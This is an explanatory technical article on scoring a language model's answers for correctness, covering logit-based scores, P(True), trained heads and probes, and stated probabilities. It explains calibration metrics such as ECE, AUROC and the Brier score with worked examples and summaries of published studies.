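# Scoring a language model's answer from its logits or a trained head, compared with asking it for a probability

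## What is being estimated, and what makes an estimate good?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It will answer questions on almost any subject, but its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a given answer is correct. With a reliable score, a user can decide which answers to accept and which to check.

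Two kinds of method produce such scores. Indirect methods compute the score from quantities inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to the word "True" after the finished answer, or the output of a small classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The other kind asks the model to state its confidence in text, as "80%" or "high". Two papers set up the comparison. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce both kinds of score on arithmetic questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mainly studied indirect methods, using Anthropic's models.

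Both families of methods aim for a score equal to the probability that the answer the model has already given is correct. Lin and colleagues kept the model's answers fixed, so any improvement had to come from better confidence estimates rather than better arithmetic. A related quantity, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. The two can differ considerably. If a model is asked for a composite integer (one with divisors besides 1 and itself) between 1 and 100 and picks a number in that range at random, it will be right about 75% of the time, so 0.75 is a fair estimate before it answers. Once it has written 51, which is 3 × 17, the score should be close to 1.

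### Tokens, logits and training

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

With only two outcomes, such as right and wrong, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between the two logits. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 0.9.

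The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

Training first adjusts the model's parameters on a very large body of text to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which can be questions paired with answers and confidences. Most publicly used models have also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses that people or automatic checks rate highly.

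### The probability of the answer's own words

The cheapest score needs no extra training and no second question. The model has already computed a probability for each token of its answer, and their product is the probability of the whole string $s$ given the question $x$:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

The first difficulty is that long answers get low probabilities whatever their merit, because each further token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) note in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this normalisation works in practice but has little theory behind it. The score that Lin and colleagues call the answer logit is normalised this way.

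Even after the correction, the probability belongs to a string of words, while the user cares about a claim. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The claim that the capital is Paris has a probability of 0.9, although the string "Paris" has only 0.5. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, had described the same effect in multiple-choice tests, where "computer" and "PC" split a finite amount of probability and a wrong option with a single common wording can score highest. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this effect cannot change which option wins when the probability lost to other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Even then, the winning option's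 probability is too low as a measure of confidence.

Offering lettered options removes most of the problem, because the whole answer is then one token, "A" or "B". In that format, Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models' probabilities were close to the observed frequencies on a wide range of tests. For free-form answers, one can sample many responses and group them by meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* with 50 responses per question, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. For base models that answered directly, this share matched the accuracy closely on nearly every combination of model and test. Their proposed explanation is that if a base model put 70% on its most likely meaning in cases where it was right only 60% of the time, a simple downward adjustment would reduce its training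 loss, so training should already have made that adjustment. The match often failed after reinforcement learning, and also on mathematics when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

Pooling by meaning doesn't help when a question has several different right answers. One of the tasks in Lin and colleagues is to name any prime number below 208. There are 46, so a model that knew them all and spread its probability evenly would give each about 0.02, even though every one is correct. Pooling would not combine these probabilities, because 37 and 41 are different answers rather than paraphrases of one answer.

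*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its average confidence, computed from the probability of its responses, fell from 77.6% to 71.0%. The gap between average confidence and accuracy narrowed, but only because confidence started about 30 points too high. Confidence moved in the wrong direction as the questions got easier, which matters when a user has to compare answers to different kinds of question.

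### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other value. In symbols, with $p$ for the score,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid p = v) = v \quad \text{for all } v \in [0,1]$$

No finite test can check this at every value, so researchers sort the answers into $M$ bins by score. In each bin $B_m$ they compare the average score, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, with the fraction of right answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin out of a total of $n$:

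$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 15 bins of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Lin and colleagues also used equal-count bins but called the result mean absolute deviation (MAD). The choice of bins affects the result, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. *VOLTA* (2026) mentions a cumulative variant that needs no bin width.

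Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. For $n_+$ right answers with scores $s_i$ and $n_-$ wrong answers with scores $s_j$,

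$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \Bigl(\mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_j\}\Bigr)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, although some papers, including one by Wang and colleagues, report it as if it did. Their results do show that the response probability ranked answers less well when some questions had several right answers. Its AUROC was 0.81 on questions with one right answer and 0.74 on a mixture of questions with one, two, four and six.

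The Brier score, which Lin and colleagues call MSE, is the mean squared difference between the score $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, where $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - c_i)^2$$

If a fraction $a$ of the answers with score $p$ are right, their average Brier score is $(p-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. The first term is the squared calibration error. The second depends only on the mix of right and wrong among these answers, and it shrinks when the score separates the two. The sum is lowest at $p = a$, so reporting the true frequency is always best. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one, as the following example shows.

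### Ten answers, six of them right

Suppose a model has answered ten questions, six correctly, and two methods have scored the answers.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for each right answer, 0.8 for each wrong one | 0.38 | 0.262 | 1 |

The constant score puts all ten answers in one bin, where the average score and the accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is 0. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. All 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the score is useless for deciding which answers to check even though it is perfectly calibrated.

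With the other method every right answer outranks every wrong one. But the six right answers have a gap of 0.1 and the four wrong ones a gap of 0.8, which gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. The Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.262, slightly worse than that of the constant. So the better ranking can be the worse probability. (The ECE here assumes that 0.8 and 0.9 fall into different bins. With four bins of equal width both land in the top one, and the ECE drops to 0.26 although no score has changed.)

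This also happens with real scores. Kadavath and colleagues trained a P(IK) classifier on trivia questions and tested it on arithmetic, where it had an AUROC of 0.928 and a Brier score of 0.194. A classifier whose training had included arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.987 and a Brier score of 0.042. The difference in AUROC is modest, but the trivia-trained classifier's Brier score is more than four times as high.

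Good calibration can also be easy to achieve. If a model gets only 5% of its answers right, a constant score of 0.05 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks much better than either row of the table. Lin and colleagues saw this problem with smaller models, which were so bad at arithmetic that a confidence of 0% for everything would have been reasonably calibrated. The fair comparison for a Brier score is therefore $a(1-a)$, the Brier score of always answering with the base rate $a$, where $a$ is the share of the task's answers that the model gets right.

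### Overfitting, distribution shift and recalibration

Overfitting happens when training fits patterns in the training examples that do not recur in new data. It can make a classifier's probabilities worse without making its classifications less accurate. Guo and colleagues observed this in an image classifier. Late in training, its error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27%, while its cross-entropy loss on the same images got worse. Once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by pushing its probabilities closer to 0 and 1. Those probabilities are too confident on new examples.

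Distribution shift means that the questions in use differ from the questions in training. The subject, the format or the base rate of correct answers may change. Lin and colleagues built a large base-rate shift into their experiment, with a median accuracy of 21% on the training tasks and 65% on the test tasks. A shift in base rate alone can ruin calibration. If the constant score of 0.6 is used on a task where 20% of answers are right, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.4.

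Recalibration tries to correct the scale of a score after training by fitting a simple function on held-out answers whose correctness is known. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax or sigmoid. Values above 1 pull the probabilities away from the extremes, and *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the best $T$ is typically above 1 because neural classifiers tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut one image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A much more flexible method, with thousands of parameters, overfitted and raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. Kadavath and colleagues found that, on three tests, a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected a model's calibration after reinforcement learning.

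Platt scaling adds an offset, replacing the logit $z$ with $az + b$. Isotonic regression is even more flexible because it can fit any step function that never decreases.

On the ten answers, a temperature of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.8 into 0.67. The Brier score improves to 0.215, which now beats the constant, but the ECE gets slightly worse, at 0.42. No temperature can push the wrong answers below 0.5, because dividing a positive logit by a positive number leaves it positive. Platt scaling can, because it adds an offset. Isotonic regression would map 0.9 to 1 and 0.8 to 0, which fits these ten answers perfectly, but ten examples are far too few to justify certainty about new answers.

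None of these methods can make a constant score of 0.6 separate right answers from wrong ones, because any function of a constant is another constant. More generally, a function that never decreases cannot move a right answer above a wrong one that scored higher. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes models close to this case, with no clear difference between the confidence they assigned to their correct and incorrect answers. Recalibration could lower such a score to the average accuracy but do little else. It also assumes that the held-out answers resemble future ones, as Guo and colleagues state, so a temperature fitted on one task may be wrong for the next.

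## How can a True/False token or a trained head score an answer?

Recalibration only rescales a score, so the score must already separate right answers from wrong ones. An answer-logit score is based on the probability of the answer's wording. A classifier instead takes the question and answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Researchers build such classifiers in four main ways: prompting the model with a True/False question, fine-tuning it on True/False questions, adding a small output layer and training it together with the model, or training a small classifier on the model's internal activations without changing the model.

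### Asking the model whether its answer is true

The prompted version is P(True), from Kadavath and colleagues. The prompt repeats the question, adds the model's own answer as a "proposed answer", lists the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends where the letter should come. The score comes from the probabilities the model gives, as the next token, to the two tokens that stand for the options. No weights change, and the basic version needs no graded answers.

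Other tokens take some of the probability, so the usual score divides by the total for the two options. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, give this ratio. With $z_T$ and $z_F$ for the logits of "True" and "False", it is

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_T}}{e^{z_T} + e^{z_F}} = \sigma(z_T - z_F)$$

Suppose the logits for "True" and "False" are 2.0 and 0.5, and all the other tokens together have half the probability. "True" then has a probability of 0.41 and "False" 0.09. "True" is more than four times as probable as "False", but 0.41 on its own would suggest doubt. Dividing 0.41 by 0.50, the combined probability of the two tokens, gives 0.82. The share of the other tokens cancels, so the result depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is 1.5 here.

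Before trying this format, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" to test whether a model could reject every answer on offer. Accuracy and calibration got much worse. Even their largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't help. Asking whether a single proposed answer was true worked better. When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

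One drawback of judging answers one at a time is that nothing forces the scores of competing answers to add up to 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that has no information about a person named Kang Ji-hwan. It might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They argue that a claim's presence in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it, especially when the model has little information on the subject. To test this, they gave the open model Qwen3-8B 1,000 trivia questions and added up P(True) over several candidate answers to each. The total had a higher mean and median on the questions that the model got wrong. This fits their explanation, so a high P(True) is weaker evidence when competing answers would have scored just as high.

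### The 2022 results for P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each model sampled answers and then scored them on five tasks: trivia questions, supplying a missing word in a passage, arithmetic, school mathematics problems with written reasoning, and short Python programs. The results are now mainly of historical interest because most models in use today are not base models.

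Zero-shot, meaning without worked examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated. Typical answers scored close to 50%, even though the 52-billion-parameter model's scores for right and wrong answers were noticeably different. (These runs were not quite free of examples. The prompt contained six, written by hand and similar to some of the tasks, and it was the first prompt that the researchers tried.)

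Few-shot prompts with 20 worked examples from the same task made P(True) reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which suggests that the model could already rank its answers and that its probabilities were mainly on the wrong scale. The researchers drew the examples at random from the test, so anyone copying the method needs graded answers from their own task. The examples may also show the model roughly how often answers to that task are right, which would improve calibration even if the model judged the particular answer no better.

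The prompt can also include other answers that the model has sampled. In the paper's example, the prompt contains a question about the third US president, five sampled answers (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington), and a final question about whether James Monroe is correct. Showing five samples clearly improved the scores on the three short-answer tasks. It helped less with mathematics problems and programs, where every sample is long. Combining the samples with the 20 worked examples gave the lowest Brier scores.

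Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) by keeping only the answers that scored above 0.5. Accuracy on these was well above accuracy on the whole task, and the difference grew with model size. They interpret this to mean that the ability to check answers improved faster than the ability to produce them. The result is good evidence that the score separates right answers from wrong ones, but weaker evidence that it is calibrated. If the answers kept all scored 0.55 and 90% of them were right, the scores would pass this test despite being far too low.

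Models also find it hard to classify their own answers. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify, whatever the size of the model doing the classifying. One possible reason is that a model tends to make mistakes that seem plausible to it, while a weaker model's mistakes seem less plausible.

### Fine-tuning the True/False token

The indirect logit of Lin and colleagues uses nearly the same input, but the model is first trained to judge answers. The model receives the question and GPT-3's answer, followed by "True/false:", and the score is the probability of "True" as the next token. To make the training set, Lin and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of about 100 types of addition and subtraction problem, had GPT-3 answer them by greedy decoding, and labelled each answer True or False. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the model for a single pass over the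 roughly 10,000 examples.

Each answer is labeled only as right or wrong, so nobody has to decide that an answer deserved a 70%, which would be hard to judge for a single arithmetic problem. Training can still produce the right probability because of how the cross-entropy loss treats a mixture of right and wrong answers.

Let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p = \sigma(z)$ be the score, where $z$ is the difference between the two logits. The loss on one answer is

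$$L = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Training changes $z$ in the direction that lowers the loss, so what matters is the derivative of $L$ with respect to $z$. The chain rule splits it into two factors, and $p(1-p)$ cancels:

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = \frac{dL}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{p-y}{p(1-p)}\cdot p(1-p) = p - y$$

At a score of 0.82, the gradient is −0.18 for a right answer, which raises the score slightly, and 0.82 for a wrong answer, which lowers it more than four times as strongly. Suppose the model gives 0.82 to a group of answers it cannot tell apart, and 60% are right. The average gradient is 0.6 × (−0.18) + 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.22, which is 0.82 − 0.60. The average gradient is zero only at a score of 0.60, so training lowers the score toward that value.

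Let $x$ be the input and $a(x) = \Pr(y=1 \mid x)$ the true probability that the answer is correct. The expected gradient is $p - a(x)$, which is zero only at $p = a(x)$. This point is the minimum because the second derivative, $p(1-p)$, is positive. Cross-entropy is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

Cross-entropy and the Brier score share a minimum but have different gradients. The gradient of the Brier score with respect to $z$ is $2(p-y)\,p(1-p)$, which is almost zero when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. For a wrong answer with a score of 0.99, the gradient is 0.99 under cross-entropy and only 0.02 under the Brier score. Cross-entropy therefore corrects confident mistakes much faster, but it also means that a single answer with the wrong label can have a large effect on the model.

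The same calculation applies to the full vocabulary, where the gradient for each token is its probability minus 1 if it is the right token, and its probability otherwise. Fine-tuning on True/False labels therefore pushes the probability of every other token towards zero. Lin and colleagues define the indirect logit using the probability of "True" alone, but after such training the ratio should give almost the same number.

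All this assumes that the loss is averaged over an unlimited supply of similar questions and that the model is flexible enough to represent $a(x)$. A real training set is finite, so the model can still overfit.

### Adding an output layer

The token "True" is only a convenient place to read the number. A trained head replaces it with a new output layer. At each token, the model has a list of internal activations, $h$, from which it would normally compute the logits of the next token. In its simplest form the head computes a single logit from the same list:

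$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights as long as $h$, and $b$ is a single offset. With 4,096 activations per token, a typical number for a model of about 7 billion parameters, the head has 4,097 parameters. It doesn't depend on how the model uses the word "True", and the program can apply it at any position in the text. But unlike P(True), it has to be trained on graded answers before it is useful.

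The gradient for the offset is again $p - y$. Once training has reached the minimum, $p - y$ averages zero over the training examples, so the average score equals the training set's base rate. This holds for any head with a free offset and no penalty on the offset's size, even if the activations predict $y$ poorly. If the base rate later shifts, the average score no longer matches it.

Training can update only the head, or the model below it as well. Kapoor and colleagues compared three setups on open models from Meta and Mistral. In all three, the input was a prompt with the question and the proposed answer, and the label was whether that answer was right or wrong.

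- In "Probe", a small neural network read the activations of the last layer while the model stayed frozen.
- In "LoRA", the same kind of network sat on top, but training also changed the model's activations.
- In "LoRA + Prompt", there was no new output layer. The model chose between "i" for no and "ii" for yes, which makes this a later relative of the indirect logit.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the resources needed to fine-tune a large model. It keeps each large weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to the original. At rank 8, which Kapoor and colleagues used, the thin matrices for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix have 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The original model still generates the answers and the adapted model only scores them, so a system has to switch between two sets of weights.

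The frozen version beat untrained scores on multiple-choice exam questions. On an open-ended version of the same exam, performing well required fine-tuning the model and phrasing the task as a question. So some information about correctness is easy to read from a frozen model, but fine-tuning can make more of it usable.

Fine-tuning also needs a limit on how far it moves the model's predictions from those of the original. Kapoor and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises large shifts. On average over six models, the penalty reduced the ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised the AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%, so it improved the scale of the scores much more than their order.

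About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler methods, and gains became small beyond 5,000. Grading is often the hard part. A program can check arithmetic, and Kadavath and colleagues graded trivia by comparing strings, but open-ended answers need a person or another model. Kapoor and colleagues used a strong language model as the grader and checked its grades against human grades. Any consistent grading error ends up in the score, because the score is trained to estimate the probability that the grader labels an answer "right".

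### Training a linear probe on frozen activations

A linear probe is a head trained with the model frozen. Only $w$ and $b$ change, so training is ordinary logistic regression. It takes little computation, and the loss has no poor local minima. The "Probe" of Kapoor and colleagues uses a small network instead, which can combine activations nonlinearly.

In a side experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer was right. The probe's input was an embedding of the question and answer together, a single list of numbers from OpenAI's embedding service. The embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to compare meanings, so the probe did not use the activations of the model that wrote the answers.

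When a linear probe works, the activations must already have contained the information in a simple form. But that information may not be a judgement about the individual answer. If long multiplications usually go wrong, a probe can score well by detecting long multiplications. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the activations could contain the information in a form that no linear formula can extract.

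### Scores that see only the question

P(True), the indirect logit and the classifiers of Kapoor and colleagues all score a finished answer. P(IK) is computed without an answer, so it estimates how often the model would answer the question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues considered having the model write this estimate as a percentage in reply to "With what confidence could you answer this question?" They hoped that worked examples would then help greatly on new kinds of question, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they trained a head instead.

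To make the labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, drawing from the model's unmodified probabilities. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The average gradient over these copies is $p - 20/30$, so the loss is lowest at a score of 0.67. The copies have the same effect as a label of 0.67.

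The input also contained ten other trivia questions with answers, mainly to keep the sampled answers in a format that string comparison could grade. The researchers applied the loss only at the last token of the question and fine-tuned the whole model together with the head. Because individual labels were noisy, they used large batches of 7,680 examples. The largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on held-out trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on new tasks.

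Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) name the two targets in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. Response calibration compares a score with the correctness of one answer, and capability calibration compares it with $\mu$, the probability that a freshly sampled answer to the question is right. Because sampling is random, even a perfect question-only score, equal to $\mu$, has an expected Brier score of $\mu(1-\mu)$ when tested against single answers. For the question with 20 right answers out of 30, that is 0.22.

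Confusing the targets in the other direction is just as harmful. Yang and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of 64 answers by Qwen3-8B would be right for each of 500 mathematics problems. Using the correctness of a single sampled answer as $\mu$ gave a mean squared error of 0.154, while a linear probe given only the question had an error of 0.013. A question-only score is also available before the model writes anything, so it is suitable for deciding how many attempts a question deserves, but it can't be used to choose the better of two answers to the same question.

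### The same names for different scores

Scores with the same name can measure different things. Yang and colleagues use "P(True)" for a prompt that contains only the question and asks whether the model can answer it correctly, with "Yes" or "No" as the reply. They acknowledge that this differs from Kadavath and colleagues' use of the term. Their score resembles P(IK) without the training. Qwen3-8B's Brier score of 0.60 on a set of difficult factual questions therefore shows how badly the model predicted its own success, not how well it would judge finished answers.

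Wang and Stengel-Eskin use "verbalized confidence" for both stated percentages and P(True), because both come from prompting the model about its confidence. But P(True) is computed from token probabilities, and the model need not write anything. In their experiments with open models, the results labeled "verbalized confidence" are for P(True), not for percentages written by the model.

Papers also differ on which models count as "black-box". Kapoor and colleagues include models that return token probabilities. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call those models "gray-box" and reserve "black-box" for models that return only text.

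### What access each method needs

| Method | Needed to compute the score | Needed for training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted P(True) | Log-probabilities of two tokens | Nothing |
| Indirect logit | Log-probabilities from the fine-tuned model | A fine-tuning service, or the weights |
| Head trained with the model | The tuned weights and the head | The weights |
| Linear probe | Activations, or embeddings from a service | Activations or embeddings of graded answers |
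| Stated probability by prompting | The model's text | Nothing |

A log-probability is the logarithm of a token's probability after the softmax. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so raw logits are unnecessary. Some companies' interfaces return log-probabilities and others don't, for commercial and technical reasons.

As of September 2026, OpenAI's documentation for its Responses API lists log-probabilities among the extra data a program can request. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, contains a working request for the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4.1 nano. If "False" is not among those 20, a program can put an upper limit on its probability but cannot compute the exact ratio. Support also depends on other settings. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on the forum, a user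 reports receiving log-probabilities with the models' reasoning switched off, but getting an empty list after also requiring the output to follow a fixed data format.

*OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to its compatibility layer for programs written for OpenAI's interface, lists the log-probability field as always empty. Google's OpenAI-compatible interface for Gemini models did not yet support log-probabilities either, according to an undated reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, on Google's developer forum. The reply does not cover Google's native interface.

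Without log-probabilities, a user can ask the True/False question many times at a temperature of 1 and calculate the share of True replies. If the true value is 0.82, the share from 100 replies has a standard error of about 0.04, so the method works but takes 100 calls for each answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin replaced P(True) with a stated number when they tested their method without access to logits. Lin and colleagues point out that some systems have no usable token probabilities, for example when part of the output comes from an external search tool.

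A separate open model can also do the scoring. Whether a finished answer is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it, and Kapoor and colleagues found that one model can learn to score another's answers. Scoring a closed model's answers then requires only their text, some grades and the open model's weights.

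## How does a model come to state a probability in words?

A program can collect a stated probability by asking the model for one and reading the reply. This requires no log-probabilities, and a person without technical knowledge can do the same by asking "How sure are you?" It is harder to get a number that reflects how often the model is right. Pretraining text contains many confident and hesitant sentences, but their writers were describing their own knowledge. Lin and colleagues note that GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz and much worse on products such as 2 × 3 × 7. If it copied human confidence, it would be too doubtful about security and too sure about arithmetic. Lin and colleagues therefore expected a model to need fine-tuning before its stated probabilities were calibrated.

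### Prompting for a number or a word

The prompt sets the scale and format for the stated probability. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked for an answer of one or two sentences, followed by "Confidence:" and a percentage, and included three worked examples with confidences of 90%, 100% and 0%. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) gave no examples and used whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 0 meant certainty that the answer is wrong and 10 meant certainty that it is right. Without that definition, 0 could also mean a blind guess, which is right a quarter of the time when there are four options. The prompt also avoided telling the model that it was an expert, because the assigned role changed the model's stated confidence.

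The order of the answer and the number also matters. If the model states the number first, it can only be an estimate like P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. When Li and colleagues asked their trained model for its confidence before its answer, its average AUROC over five tests fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

Probabilities stated in words have to be translated into numbers. Lin and colleagues used five categories, each covering 20 percentage points, and replaced each with its midpoint: 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. A midpoint is at most 0.1 away from the probability it replaces, so the rounding adds at most 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected Brier score. They first called the categories "lowest" to "highest", but "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better. The model learned what each label stood for through fine-tuning, so it didn't need the words' ordinary meanings.

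Li and colleagues also let the model express its confidence in its own words, which produced sentences such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". They had another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, convert each sentence to a percentage. The resulting score depends on both models, since a different model might convert "fairly certain" to a different number.

### Two ways to read the reply

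Suppose that after "Confidence:" the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the token "90", 0.3 to "80" and 0.2 to "50". Greedy decoding writes "90", so the stated probability is 0.9. The alternative is to average the values, weighted by the probabilities of their tokens. With $q_i$ for the probability of token $i$ and $v_i$ for the value it stands for, the average is

$$\bar v = \sum_i q_i v_i = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.79$$

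Lin and colleagues call this "Expected Value decoding" and compute it from the five most probable tokens. If the probabilities of those five add up to less than 1, the weighted sum has to be divided by their total, as in the True/False ratio.

The average can separate answers that greedy decoding leaves tied. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "90" and 0.1 to "80" for a second answer, the most likely token is again "90", but the average is 0.89. Averaging helps most when the scale is coarse. On questions with several right answers, it improved the Brier score of Lin and colleagues' five-word version from 0.290 to 0.260, but improved their percentage version only from 0.220 to 0.215. They also found a larger difference between averaging and greedy decoding when the model had seen few examples.

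But the average requires log-probabilities, just as P(True) does, though repeated sampling can approximate both. Lin and colleagues concede that the average is "less in the spirit of verbalized probabilities", and it is a logit method except for the wording of the prompt. Results for "verbalized confidence" are therefore hard to compare unless the papers report how they got a probability from the model's reply.

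The meaning of the weights is also unclear. A probability of 0.5 on "90" might reflect real doubt between 90% and lower values, or only how often people write "90" in such contexts. *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues more broadly against basing estimates of real-world events on token log-probabilities, on the grounds that different stages of training and different uses call for output distributions that can conflict. That objection applies to the weighted average and to P(True), but much less to a number the model writes out.

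A more practical problem is that some vocabularies split numbers into single digits. "15" and "100" then begin with the same token, and the probability of that token doesn't show which number is coming. A scale from 0 to 9 avoids this, and Li and colleagues used one for two of their three models. If the ten values are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, rounding a probability to the nearest value adds at most 0.003 to the expected Brier score.

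### Labels from accuracy on similar questions

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target text for every example. For the indirect logit, the target was "True" or "False", which a program could supply by checking the arithmetic. For a stated probability, the target should be the probability that the answer is right, which nobody can observe. If GPT-3 answers 897 to 952 − 55, a program can confirm that 897 is correct, but this doesn't show whether the target should be 60% or 95%.

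Lin and colleagues replaced the missing number with the model's accuracy on the same type of question. For each type, they took the same 100 answers as for the indirect logit, calculated the percentage that were right, and used that whole-number percentage as the label for every answer. If GPT-3 got 19 out of 100 right, all 100 answers got the label "19%", including the 19 right ones.

The labels are therefore crude for individual answers. Lin and colleagues give the example of 10 × 10 = 100, which might get a low label because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. Similarly, their sample prompt includes the correct rounding of 57,368 to 57,400 with a confidence of 19%, and the correct answer 51 to "What is 7 less than 58?" with 44%.

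Labels assigned by question type can still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 two-digit products right, including ten easy ones, like 10 × 10, that it always gets right. If all 100 answers are labelled 20%, the label matches their accuracy, and the Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the easy ones are instead labelled 100% and the other 90 are labelled with their own accuracy, 10/90 or about 11%, the labels are still calibrated, but the Brier score improves to 0.089. Labelling by type reduces discrimination because it ignores the difference between easy and hard questions of the same type.

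Lin and colleagues saw a related effect during training. In their example, two questions of the same type, one answered correctly and one not, both get the label 50%. Scores of 100% and 0% would match the outcomes exactly, but the training loss penalises them. As training went on, the loss against the labels kept falling, while the Brier score against the actual outcomes on the training questions levelled off or got worse, so they stopped after about 2,700 examples.

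Another weakness of cross-entropy is that it doesn't account for how close two numbers are. If the label is "70", the loss depends only on the probability of "70", so putting the remaining probability on "71" gives the same loss as putting it on "5". The fine-tuned GPT-3 seemed to state only numbers that had appeared as labels.

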